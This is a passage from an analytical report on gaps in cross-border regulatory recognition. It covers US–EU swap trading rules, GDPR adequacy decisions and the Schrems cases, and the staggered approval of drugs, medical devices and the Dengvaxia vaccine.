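Some of this movement was only a change in how trades were recorded. American banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014, but Levinson reports that they were trading as vigorously as ever. The CFTC's final guidance of 2013 counted only explicit guarantees from an American parent, so banks asked clients to accept swaps without one and booked them through London affiliates. The data then recorded these trades as European. One lawyer estimated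 that the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. ISDA's figures therefore overstate how far American banks withdrew from the euro market.

The banks said they had little choice, because European platforms were turning them away and foreign clients were threatening to leave. Their trade body also argued that removing guarantees reduced the risk passing back to the United States. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought that in a crisis the risk from such trades almost always returns to the parent bank. Most clients got no better price for giving up the guarantee, and one bank told a hedge fund to sign or find another dealer. Perhaps clients expected the parent to pay anyway, or perhaps they had no bargaining power.

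The guarantee loophole was a weakness in the American rule and would have existed whatever the Europeans did. It was worth using because London did not yet have an equivalent trading duty.

In *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform*, Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021) studied the wider G20 reforms, which also covered clearing, reporting, capital and collateral. They scored the progress of 18 countries and the EU on these reforms from 2010 to 2019 and compared it with where the five largest American dealers held their interest rate swaps. The banks moved up to 60% of this activity abroad, particularly to places with lighter regulation. Citigroup was the most extreme case. It held almost all its positions in the United States in 2010 and more than 60% of them abroad by the end of 2015.

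Gandré and colleagues conclude that global risk rose because positions moved to countries less prepared to monitor them. Their data are better evidence that positions moved than that risk rose. The data record the face value of contracts, which can be large even when a bank's gains and losses nearly cancel out. The Federal Reserve also continued to supervise the banks' worldwide operations.

### Protecting market power, or escaping bad rules?

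*Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity*, a Bank of England working paper by Benos, Payne and Vasios (2016), studied about 629,000 trades from January 2013 to September 2014. It compared how trading changed in dollar swaps that had to trade on the platforms with how it changed in similar swaps without the new rule. The main comparison group was euro swaps on the same official list, because over 80% of trading in these involved no American and so escaped the duty.

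Dollar swaps became cheaper to trade. Measures of how widely their prices varied around a benchmark improved by 12% to 19% relative to euro swaps, which saved clients roughly $3 million to $6 million a day. The share of clients who dealt with only one dealer fell from about 28% to 8%. A second comparison, with dollar swaps of lengths outside the mandate, gave weaker results, and the difference was not statistically significant on two of the measures. The improvement may have spread to those swaps too, because a good price for a ten-year swap helps a client judge the price of a nine-year one.

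The paper also confirms the split in the euro market. The share of trading between US and non-US parties fell from around 20% to 5%. The whole decline came from trades between dealers, and trades involving clients showed no such split. Among dealers with desks on both sides of the Atlantic, the non-US desks' share of euro trading with other dealers rose from 75% to 95%. Dealers who had always worked mainly from Europe hardly changed.

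Benos and colleagues suggest that the dealers were protecting their market power. A newcomer can quote good prices to clients only if it can pass its risk on to other dealers. The established dealers had to let newcomers in on American platforms, but could keep them out by trading from London. Benos and colleagues call their evidence consistent with this motive but "not direct proof" of it, since trading records show where a desk traded, not why.

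J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became the agency's chairman, blamed the rules. He had spent thirteen years as an executive at a firm that ran platforms for trading between banks. In *Pro-Reform Reconsideration of the CFTC Swaps Trading Rules*, Giancarlo (2015) argued that the agency had copied its rules from futures markets, whose standard contracts suit an order book, but that many swaps trade only occasionally. He said that allowing so few ways to trade had led foreign firms to avoid firms labeled "US persons".

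He also rejected the view that the split was a temporary effect of timing. He wrote that Europe did not intend to copy the American rules, and that markets rarely come back once they leave a country. His example was the Eurodollar market, in which banks outside the United States take deposits in dollars. It grew in London while American law capped the interest that banks could pay, and it stayed there after the cap ended.

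The client data count against part of Giancarlo's argument, because if the platforms had worked badly for everyone, clients should have been leaving too. Dan Berkovitz, a fellow commissioner, used the Bank of England results when he opposed Giancarlo's plan to loosen the rules. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, Berkovitz (2018) warned that letting platforms exclude some types of trader would allow the largest banks to stop rivals from competing for customers. Both sides accept that dealers disliked the rules, but they disagree about whether this was due to a defect in the rules or a result of making dealers compete.

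Giancarlo's warning that a divided market would become more fragile under stress is harder to test, because Benos and colleagues studied a fairly calm period. In a VoxEU column, they acknowledged this limit and predicted that the split would shrink or disappear once Europe had similar rules.

### Recognition timed to the European start date

From 3 January 2018, EU law was due to require EU firms to trade listed swaps on an EU platform or on a foreign one that the Commission had recognised. American law would still require a registered platform whenever a US person took part. The American and EU lists of swaps were almost the same, and Markets Media counted only four contracts that appeared on one and not the other. A German bank and a New York bank trading with each other would therefore have struggled to find a platform that satisfied both laws.

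They avoided this through an equivalence decision, a finding that another jurisdiction's rules achieve the same results, so that complying with them is enough. (For personal data, the EU's counterpart is the adequacy decision.) In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2238* (2017), officials checked the American system against four conditions:

- Regulators must authorise and effectively supervise the platforms.
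- Platforms must have clear rules on which contracts they admit, so that trading is fair and orderly.
- Issuers of the traded instruments must publish regular information. This barely applies to interest rate swaps, which have no issuing company behind them.
- The law must prohibit insider dealing and market manipulation.

The United States also had to offer similar recognition to EU platforms. American law allows this for foreign platforms under "comparable, comprehensive" supervision at home. The Commission and the CFTC announced a common approach in October 2017. The Commission adopted its decision on 5 December, covering 14 American exchanges and 23 swap execution facilities, according to the National Law Review. The CFTC issued its order three days later. It exempted 16 EU platforms from registration, according to the law firm Skadden's note *CFTC and European Commission Implement Common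 Approach on Certain Derivatives Trading Venues* (2017). The order took effect on 3 January 2018, the same day as the European duty (CFTC (2017)).

Both governments had good reasons to agree, since EU firms needed the dollar market, much of which was on American platforms, and American banks wanted access to the euro market. Under the arrangement, the CFTC accepted that an American bank could meet its trading duty on a platform under European supervision. The arrangement did not require either regulator to enforce the other's rules, unlike the reciprocity used for bank capital buffers.

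### Did the market reunite?

After January 2018, an American and a European dealer could trade a euro swap on a recognised EU platform and satisfy both laws. The two groups could therefore reunite the market by dealing with each other again, without any trading having to return to New York.

The available evidence suggests that European and American dealers resumed trading together slowly, if at all. Giancarlo (2019), in *Keynote Address of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo*, said that non-American firms were still avoiding US persons in certain swaps, though he was arguing for new rules at the time and had an interest in saying so. Gandré and colleagues found only a slight reversal between 2015 and 2019 in the share of swaps that American banks held abroad, even as other countries caught up. But that measure shows where banks book their swaps, so it can't establish whether European and American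 dealers were trading together again. Trading data should have answered the question, but *Swaps data*, a 2018 article on Risk.net, said that the new EU reporting rules had so far failed to show how much trading took place in Europe.

A slow return would fit Giancarlo's prediction, but it would also fit the market-power explanation if dealers had grown used to trading within a closed group. Traders also prefer a market where many others already trade, which makes any move between markets hard to reverse.

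Brexit then complicated the comparison. When the UK left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, its trading rules were still largely those inherited from the EU, but the Commission had not issued an equivalence decision for its platforms, so EU banks could no longer use them for the swaps covered by the duty. The UK platforms' share of euro swap trading fell from almost 40% to 10%, according to IFR's *Interbank trading drives post-Brexit swap migration*. Because the Commission still recognised the American platforms, some of the business went to New York, as *New York extends post-Brexit gains in euro swaps trading* (Jones, 2021) reported.

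## Personal data: the GDPR and the years without an adequacy decision

The Commission did not recognise British swap platforms after Brexit, but in June 2021 it recognised British data protection law, so companies in the EU could keep sending customer records and payroll files to the UK. Data transfers to the United States have been less stable. The Commission has recognised American protection of personal data three times since 2000, and the EU's highest court has struck down two of those decisions, leaving no decision in force for nine months after the first ruling and almost three years after the second.

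The European rule on data transfers applied the whole time, but the adequacy decisions that made it easy to follow were in force for only part of it. In swap trading, by contrast, the gap opened because one side's rule started years before the other's. Privacy law had a gap of that kind too, in 2018, when the GDPR began to apply and many other countries had nothing as strict.

### Two years' notice

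The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. It lets people see, correct and sometimes delete the data that an organisation holds on them, and complain to a national data protection authority. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and it entered into force the following month, but its duties applied only from 25 May 2018, which gave firms and regulators two years to prepare.

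A 1995 directive had already set principles similar to much of the GDPR and restricted the export of personal data. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* that the GDPR changed the export rules only marginally but increased the penalties, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Facebook, 4% of 2017 revenue would have been about $1.6 billion. In October 2018 the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. This was the maximum under the old law, which applied because the conduct came before the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

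### Facebook's new terms

Until 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. In April 2018, five weeks before the GDPR began to apply, Reuters reported that Facebook was rewriting its terms so that only Europeans would keep the Irish contract. About 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would instead have a contract with Facebook Inc. in California. LinkedIn made a similar change the next month.

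This mattered because of what triggers the GDPR. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of web traffic before and after the law, sorts visits into four groups by the locations of the website and the user.

| | User in the EU | User outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in the EU | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| Company based elsewhere | GDPR applies | GDPR does not apply |

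Facebook moved 1.5 billion people from the upper right cell to the lower right. The change was lawful and no staff, servers or customers had to move, so in the break-even test both the cost of moving and the expected penalty were close to zero, and even a slight reduction in legal exposure made it worthwhile. Facebook could not do the same for its European users, because the GDPR applies to them wherever the company is.

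Facebook replied that the change made no practical difference. "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere," the company told Reuters in a statement, whichever Facebook company the user's contract was with. That may have been true of the privacy settings and controls that users saw. But under the Irish contract a user in Indonesia could complain to the Irish data protection authority or sue in an Irish court, and from 25 May 2018 the GDPR's stronger rights and larger fines would have backed the complaint. The change removed that option and left those users with American law, whatever protection their own countries offered, and a promise that Facebook could revise.

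In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking earlier privacy promises, far more than any European authority has fined it. But users can't oblige the FTC to take up a complaint, whereas the GDPR requires an authority to handle each one it receives. The change of terms doesn't show that Facebook went on to treat these users' data any worse.

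The gap later closed for some of them. Brazil's General Data Protection Law, which resembles the GDPR, took effect in September 2020 and protects people in Brazil wherever the company is based. Brazilians therefore went without such protection for about 28 months, and their data protection authority could not fine companies until August 2021. India didn't pass a comparable law until 2023. In 2018, Facebook could not have known how long these gaps would last.

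### How the EU recognises another country's protection

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data because a company could otherwise easily avoid the law by collecting data in Paris and processing it in a country without privacy law. The simplest way to satisfy the restriction is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for transfers there to be treated like transfers within the EU.

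According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission first proposes a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, then gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers.

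The foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its laws need not be identical. The Commission looks at the country's data protection rules, its respect for the rule of law, its government's access to personal data, and whether an independent authority enforces the rules. Ferracane and colleagues note that the Commission's published criteria also include its overall political relationship with the country. Many countries have copied the GDPR without receiving a decision, while the United States, which has no comparable national law, has received three. The American decisions cover only companies that certify each year that they follow a negotiated set of principles.

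The formal steps take months. For Brazil, the Commission opened the procedure on 5 September 2025, the Board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the decision followed on 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* (2026). Brazil's law had been in effect for more than five years by then. Most of the time before a decision goes into earlier talks and waiting for the other country to change its law.

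### Standard clauses, the fallback

Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, a template that the Commission publishes. The exporter in the EU and the recipient abroad sign it, and the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards. For transfers within the group, multinationals can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which data protection authorities must approve.

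Contractual clauses cost more than relying on an adequacy decision. Ferracane and colleagues describe firms paying for specialists, audits and maps of where their data goes, and redrafting the clauses each time their use of the data changes. Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs more on a small firm than on Facebook.

The clauses also can't bind the foreign government, however they are drafted, because they are a contract between two companies. That government's intelligence services may be able to demand the data whatever the companies have agreed.

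### Two annulments

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, built his cases on that weakness. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, he complained to the Irish authority about Facebook's transfers. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled Safe Harbor, the first arrangement for transfers to the United States, in October 2015. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Court held in this ruling, now known as *Schrems I*, that American law allowed government access beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy.

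Regulators gave companies about four months to find another legal basis. The Commission launched the replacement, Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. It was more detailed than Safe Harbor and included American assurances about complaints and redress. Schrems had already described the plan as "ten layers of lipstick on a pig", according to *The Future of International Data Transfers* (2024), and he soon went back to court. On 16 July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the Court annulled Privacy Shield on the same grounds as Safe Harbor, this time with no grace period.

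| Arrangement | Start | End | Time until the next decision | Companies taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000 | 6 October 2015 | 9 months | over 4,500 |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 | 2 years 11 months | over 5,300 |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | in force | | over 3,700 |

The United States had no adequacy decision for nearly half the time between the end of Safe Harbor and the start of the current framework.

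In 2020 the Court upheld the standard clauses but required exporters to check for themselves whether the law of the destination undermines them. If it does, the exporter must add further protection, such as encryption that the recipient can't undo, or stop the transfer. Each company therefore had to assess another country's surveillance law, which the Commission had just misjudged for the second time.

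### How Meta kept transferring

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, kept sending its European users' data to the United States under clauses signed between its Irish and American companies. The kind of encryption the Court had in mind was of little use because Meta's American systems had to read the data to run the service.

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2020, within weeks of the ruling, the regulator told Facebook of its preliminary view that the transfers should stop. Facebook challenged the inquiry in the Irish High Court, which paused the inquiry and then rejected the challenge in May 2021. The regulator sent a draft decision to the other national authorities in July 2022. Some objected that it contained no fine, and in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board ruled that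 the Irish regulator must impose one.

The Irish regulator announced its decision on 22 May 2023. It found that the clauses and Meta's additional safeguards had not dealt with the risks the Court had identified. It fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that point. It also gave the company five months to suspend further transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing the data it had already sent to the United States there. Meta said it would appeal.

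Seven weeks later, on 10 July 2023, the Commission adopted the decision on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. It rested on an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2022, which limited intelligence gathering to what was necessary and proportionate and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Meta still had about three of the five months left. It joined the framework and never had to interrupt its transfers.

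### Did the fine close the window?

The fine came 34 months after the ruling. The new adequacy decision closed the gap before the order to stop the transfers took effect.

The fine was also too small to make stopping the better choice, even for a firm certain of being fined. Spread over those 34 months, it comes to about €35 million a month. It equalled roughly four days of Meta's 2022 revenue and a little over a quarter of the legal maximum, which is 4% of annual revenue. Stopping would have put Meta's whole European business at risk. In early 2022 the company told investors that, without a new framework or another lawful basis for transfers, it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe.

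The Irish regulator had argued for an order without a fine, on the grounds that Meta had acted in good faith by using clauses that the Court had upheld. This argument has some merit, since the Court had not told companies which transfers to stop, thousands of other firms were using the same clauses, and negotiators were working on a new framework for much of the period. But the other authorities had a stronger argument about how serious the breach was. Meta was continuously sending the data of hundreds of millions of people, and the Irish regulator had told it in August 2020 that the practice looked unlawful.

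If the preliminary view of August 2020 had become binding within a few months, it would have done much more than a late fine, because Meta would have had to rebuild its systems or withdraw while there was still no adequacy decision. A court challenge, a slow draft and a dispute among regulators delayed the order. The duty was in force in every member state throughout, and only enforcement lagged.

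The fine may have more effect in any later gap. Regulators now have a reasoned decision that contractual clauses alone did not make this kind of transfer lawful, so Meta would find it harder to claim that the law was unclear. The chance of a penalty, p in the break-even test, has risen for every large platform that American intelligence law covers.

The fine doesn't cover the longer period before the annulments. Companies that relied on Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield then broke no rule, yet the Court found that the protection had been inadequate. For Safe Harbor, that period lasted 15 years. Recognizing another country's protections too generously can expose people for longer than the gap after the recognition ends.

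### What the numbers show

Measuring these gaps is difficult because much of the data moves inside companies. Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025) came closest to observing one in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*. Between August and December 2022, when the United States had no adequacy decision, they loaded the most popular websites in 19 EU countries through home connections on more than 1,000 networks, recorded every server that answered, and worked out where each one was. If a server answered faster than a signal could travel to its supposed location and back, they knew it had to be closer.

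On average, 2.3% of the servers that answered users in each country were in places without an adequacy decision. The same was true of 1.4% of the known trackers, which are third-party servers that follow people between websites. The figures ranged from almost nothing for users in Belgium and Denmark to 4.6% of servers for users in Poland. For users in all but four countries, such trackers were most often in the United States.

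The low figures do not show that the gap stopped transfers. Websites put servers near their users because pages load faster that way, so many firms would have kept their servers in Europe even without any law. The study also recorded only the server that answered the browser. If a European data centre answered and then copied the data to California, the study would count only the European server, so it would have missed the transfers for which Ireland fined Meta.

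Ferracane and colleagues looked at trade instead, using data from 1995 to 2020 and the 14 adequacy decisions made by 2020. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading between them. Their main version covers all industries and tests whether trade in digital sectors (telecoms, IT services, publishing and broadcasting, and electronic equipment) grew faster than other trade after an adequacy decision. It controls for anything that affects a country's exports or imports in one industry in a given year, and anything that affects a pair of countries in that year.

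For countries other than the United States, the estimated coefficient was 0.083. Because the model works in proportions, the effect is

e^0.083 − 1 ≈ 8.7%

For the two American frameworks, the same calculation gives about 8.4%, though the evidence was weaker, meeting only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. The published version, *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), puts the overall effect at 7–9% compared with non-digital trade. It also finds that trade rose between countries that each held a decision, because data may pass between them, but only when the United States was among those countries.

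The result depends on the method. When the researchers looked at digital sectors alone, the American frameworks were associated with about 7% more trade and the other decisions with no detectable change, nearly the reverse of the main version. When they widened the definition of digital trade to include finance, health and education, the direct effect found in the main version disappeared. Recognition seems to help digital trade somewhat, but it is less clear whose recognition helps most.

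The study provides little evidence on what happens when recognition lapses. Its data end in 2020, and its main model treats only 2015 as a year without an adequacy decision for the United States. One of its checks produced a large negative figure for the United States, which the researchers suggest may reflect a fall in digital exports after Safe Harbor ended. This explanation is possible, but the figure is only a by-product of the check. If most firms switched to contractual clauses, as Meta did, trade may not have fallen much.

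### Expiry dates and periodic review

An adequacy decision can go out of date if the other country changes its law or its government stops keeping its commitments. The EU has two ways of catching this before a court does, and they lead to different outcomes if nobody acts.

Most adequacy decisions have no expiry date. The GDPR requires the Commission to review them at least every four years and report its findings. If the Commission is late with a review or reluctant to act on it, the decision stays in force. A report on the older decisions was due by May 2020, but the Commission didn't publish its first review of them until 15 January 2024. The review covered eleven countries and territories, including Switzerland, whose decision dated from 2000, and the Commission kept all eleven decisions in force.

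The 2021 adequacy decisions for the UK contained a sunset clause, under which they would expire in June 2025 unless the Commission renewed them. The UK was amending its data protection law at the time, and three days before the deadline the Commission extended the decisions by six months so that it could assess the changes. It renewed them on 19 December 2025, eight days before the new deadline. The European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) gives the next expiry date as 27 December 2031, and there will be a review after four years.

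An expiry date means that those who want recognition to continue have to make the case for it. The Commission has to collect fresh evidence and consult the Data Protection Board and the member states again, and the other country knows while drafting its law that a vote is coming. But a missed deadline could open a gap for reasons unrelated to privacy. The British extension avoided that, but if a regulator always extends at the last minute, the expiry date works like an ordinary review, and companies can't tell until days beforehand whether they will need contractual clauses.

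Brazil's decision, in force since 28 January 2026, has no expiry date but must be reviewed within four years. Unusually, Brazil's authority recognised the EU's protection at the same time. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* reports that the Commission calls the result the largest area of safe data flows, covering over 670 million people. According to eucrim, a European law journal, each side will monitor the other and may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if protection falls short.

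### The third American decision under challenge

The Data Privacy Framework passed its first review in October 2024, when the Commission concluded that American authorities had put its main elements in place. In the first court case against the framework, Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of the French data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, as Allioui (2025) describes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*.

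Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the court that decided both Schrems cases. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he has four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the Data Protection Review Court do not make it independent enough.
- An executive order set up the review court, so it is not a tribunal established by law.
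- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.
- The president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect it.

While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the FTC at will. The Commission's 2023 decision had expressly relied on the independence of the FTC, which enforces the promises that companies make under the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in that decision and called for its withdrawal. A month later Talus, chair of the Data Protection Board, asked the Commission in a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), to assess whether the framework still worked as intended.

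Officials on both sides played down the ruling. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein, the framework's American director, as seeing no "practical impact". Greenstein said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and that most complaints would be settled before reaching it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the judgment mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, also reject the view that the ruling brings down the system for complaints about surveillance.

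The distinction between the two sides of the framework is fair, because surveillance was the deciding issue in both earlier annulments. Greenstein's point about practical impact is weaker, since the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether an independent authority exists, and an agency can keep enforcing the rules for years after losing its independence.

In November 2026 Klingvall described the Commission's assessment as "ongoing". The Court had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was preparing another case but had not filed it. If the Court annuls the decision, the participating companies will have to rely on clauses again. They would be in a stronger position than in 2020, because the 2022 executive order also protects data sent under clauses, but only as long as no president revokes the order.

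## Medicines, vaccines and devices: first approvals and joint reviews

A single adequacy decision by the European Commission covers every company that sends data to the country in question, but drug makers have no equivalent. Almost every country with a developed drug regulator forbids the sale of a new medicine until its own regulator has approved it, and an approval in Washington has no legal force in Ottawa or Canberra. This duty to keep a product off the market while a review is pending is called a standstill.

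The gap in this field therefore comes mainly from regulators' limited recognition of each other's approvals. Most rich countries have had similar rules for decades, but each regulator starts its review when the company files there and reaches its own decision. Patients in one country may get a drug months or years before patients in another.

### Why the same drug arrives at different times

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually decides first. Health economist Irene Papanicolas and colleagues followed 241 drugs that the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2014 and 2018. Companies filed 70% of the drugs with the FDA first, according to *Study* (Craven, 2026), a news article on the research. The table gives median times in months.

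| Regulator | Delay in filing, after the first filing anywhere | Length of review | Delay in approval, after the FDA's | Share of drugs approved by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 9.6 | | 98% |
| EU | 0.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 85% |
| Japan | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 49% |
| Canada | 7.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 71% |
| Australia | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 63% |

Slow reviews explain little of the delay outside Europe. Australia's regulator took two months longer than the FDA to review a typical drug, but companies applied there a year and a half after their first filing elsewhere. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, also conclude that late filing is the main cause of late approval. Two of the three work for the drug maker Eli Lilly, which gains from faster approvals, but their figures come mostly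 from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research group that tracks drug regulators.

Companies choose the order of countries in which they file largely for commercial reasons. In the United States a company can set its own launch price, while elsewhere it usually has to negotiate one. Launch price and market size both affected how long companies waited to file. Companies filed drugs of moderate or high medical value about six months earlier than drugs of low value, so the longest delays often affect the drugs that matter least to patients. Drugs for rare diseases were an exception, reaching regulators about four months later than others.

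The gaps can change quickly. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports CIRS figures showing that the median time between a drug's first filing elsewhere and its filing in Japan rose from 71 days in 2022 to 727 days in 2024. Japan approved almost as many new drugs as the FDA in 2024, possibly because companies were belatedly bringing older drugs there, which would raise the median even if they were filing new drugs as quickly as before.

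### Patients who wait and patients who go first

If a medicine would prevent 200 deaths a year in some country and arrives there 18 months late, about 300 people die who might have lived. But the same delay protects people if the drug turns out to be dangerous. Regulators can't be sure beforehand whether it is, because a trial with a few thousand participants will usually miss a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000. That harm shows up only in general use, and most of the early patients are in the country that approves the drug first.

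The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. An American company applied to the FDA in September 1960, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. Her doubts grew in early 1961, when she read a report of nerve damage in adults. The application was still pending in November 1961, when the German company withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe limb defects in babies. Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where the American company had given samples to doctors. The delay protected American families from a danger that doctors had not yet identified when Kelsey first held up the application.

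### Medical devices that reached Europe first

Medical devices have often gone on sale in Europe before the United States. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies, which national governments designate, certify that a device meets European requirements, and it can then carry the CE mark and be sold. In the US, the FDA itself reviews new high-risk devices and requires clinical data on whether they work. Most other devices go through a lighter process and need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

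*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 206 of them had approval in both the EU and the United States, and 129 of those (63%) had reached Europe first. The median delay before American approval was one month for devices on the lighter approval route and 36.3 months for new devices on the strictest one, according to *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a report on the cardiology news site TCTMD.

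Hwang and colleagues then searched for safety alerts and recalls. They found them for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%), a group that includes the 103 without American approval, and for 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for device type, regulatory route, company size and the passage of time, devices approved first in the EU had alerts or recalls at almost three times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.9). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

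The study can't establish that early approval caused the problems, because companies chose where to launch. If they took their riskier designs to Europe because approval was easier there, the designs would explain part of the difference. An alert also doesn't necessarily mean anyone was injured, since some recalls correct a minor fault. Devices that pass strict review are also recalled. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 27% of the high-risk devices approved through the strictest American route between 2008 and 2017 had been recalled by the end of 2019. Hwang and colleagues also did not measure how many European patients benefited from earlier access.

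Fewer of those patients may have used the devices than the approval dates suggest. Hwang told TCTMD that doctors in Europe tend to wait for trial results, so devices approved without them sell poorly at first. But Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trial for only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations.

Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart and blood-vessel devices with the CE mark. Seven also had American approval, which came three to seven years after the CE mark. For another four, the FDA had refused approval, or the American application or trial had stopped because of doubts about safety or effectiveness. One of these four, Symplicity, was designed to treat high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney. It received the CE mark in 2008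 after a small safety study, and in 2014 a trial with 535 patients failed to show that it worked.

The FDA later approved some of these devices. It refused Watchman, an implant that seals off a pouch in the heart to prevent strokes, in 2009, then approved it in 2015 after a second trial. It approved a redesigned Symplicity in 2023. European patients therefore had some useful technology years earlier, but for much of that time neither they nor their doctors had good evidence that it worked.

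Europe's device rule was weaker than America's mainly because it required less evidence, not because it came late. The EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017 that requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices, a unique identification number for each and a public summary of its safety and performance. The regulation's main requirements have applied since May 2021.

A 2023 amendment allowed many older devices that already held certificates to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, while their manufacturers seek new ones. Damkjær and colleagues add that the public database meant to hold the new information was still not fully working in June 2024. They found 139 studies of device regulation, only nine of which examined approval in the EU, largely because so little European data is public. Nobody has repeated the Hwang study on devices approved under the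 new law, so it is unknown whether the difference in alerts has narrowed.

### Dengvaxia

The French company Sanofi Pasteur launched Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, in countries where dengue was common, years before Europe or the United States approved it. This reversed the usual order for new medicines. Mexico and the Philippines licensed Dengvaxia in December 2015.

Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus with four types, and infection with one type gives lasting protection against that type only. A second infection with a different type is the most likely to be severe, partly because antibodies from the first can help the new virus enter cells. The main fear about any dengue vaccine is that it might act like a first infection in someone who has never had the disease, so that their first real infection carries the higher risk of a second one.

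Sanofi tested its dengue vaccine on children in ten countries in Asia and Latin America. In the 25 months after the first dose, severe dengue was 93% less common among vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 than among those given a placebo, and hospital admissions for dengue were 81% lower. But among children aged 2 to 5, the vaccinated group had more admissions over three years, although the excess could have been chance. Young children are less likely to have had dengue before, so the cause might have been either their age or their lack of past infection. The researchers could not tell which, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only some participants.

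Because of the uncertainty, regulators licensed the vaccine only from the age of nine. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised using it only where at least 70% of the target age group had already had dengue. In April 2016 the Philippines began vaccinating children aged 9 and 10 at schools in badly affected regions, without testing them for past infection. By November 2017 more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, and about 370,000 had received all three.

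That month Sanofi announced the results of a new blood test that could distinguish the traces of a real infection from those of the vaccine. The company used blood taken from every trial participant a month after the third dose to work out who had been infected before vaccination. The table, from *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019), gives hazard ratios over five years, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means that vaccinated children did worse than similar children who received the placebo.

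| Group | Hospital admission for dengue | Severe dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Never infected, aged 2–16 | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) | 2.87 (1.09–7.61) |
| Never infected, aged 9–16 | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) | 2.44 (0.47–12.56) |
| Already infected, aged 9–16 | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) | 0.16 (0.07–0.37) |

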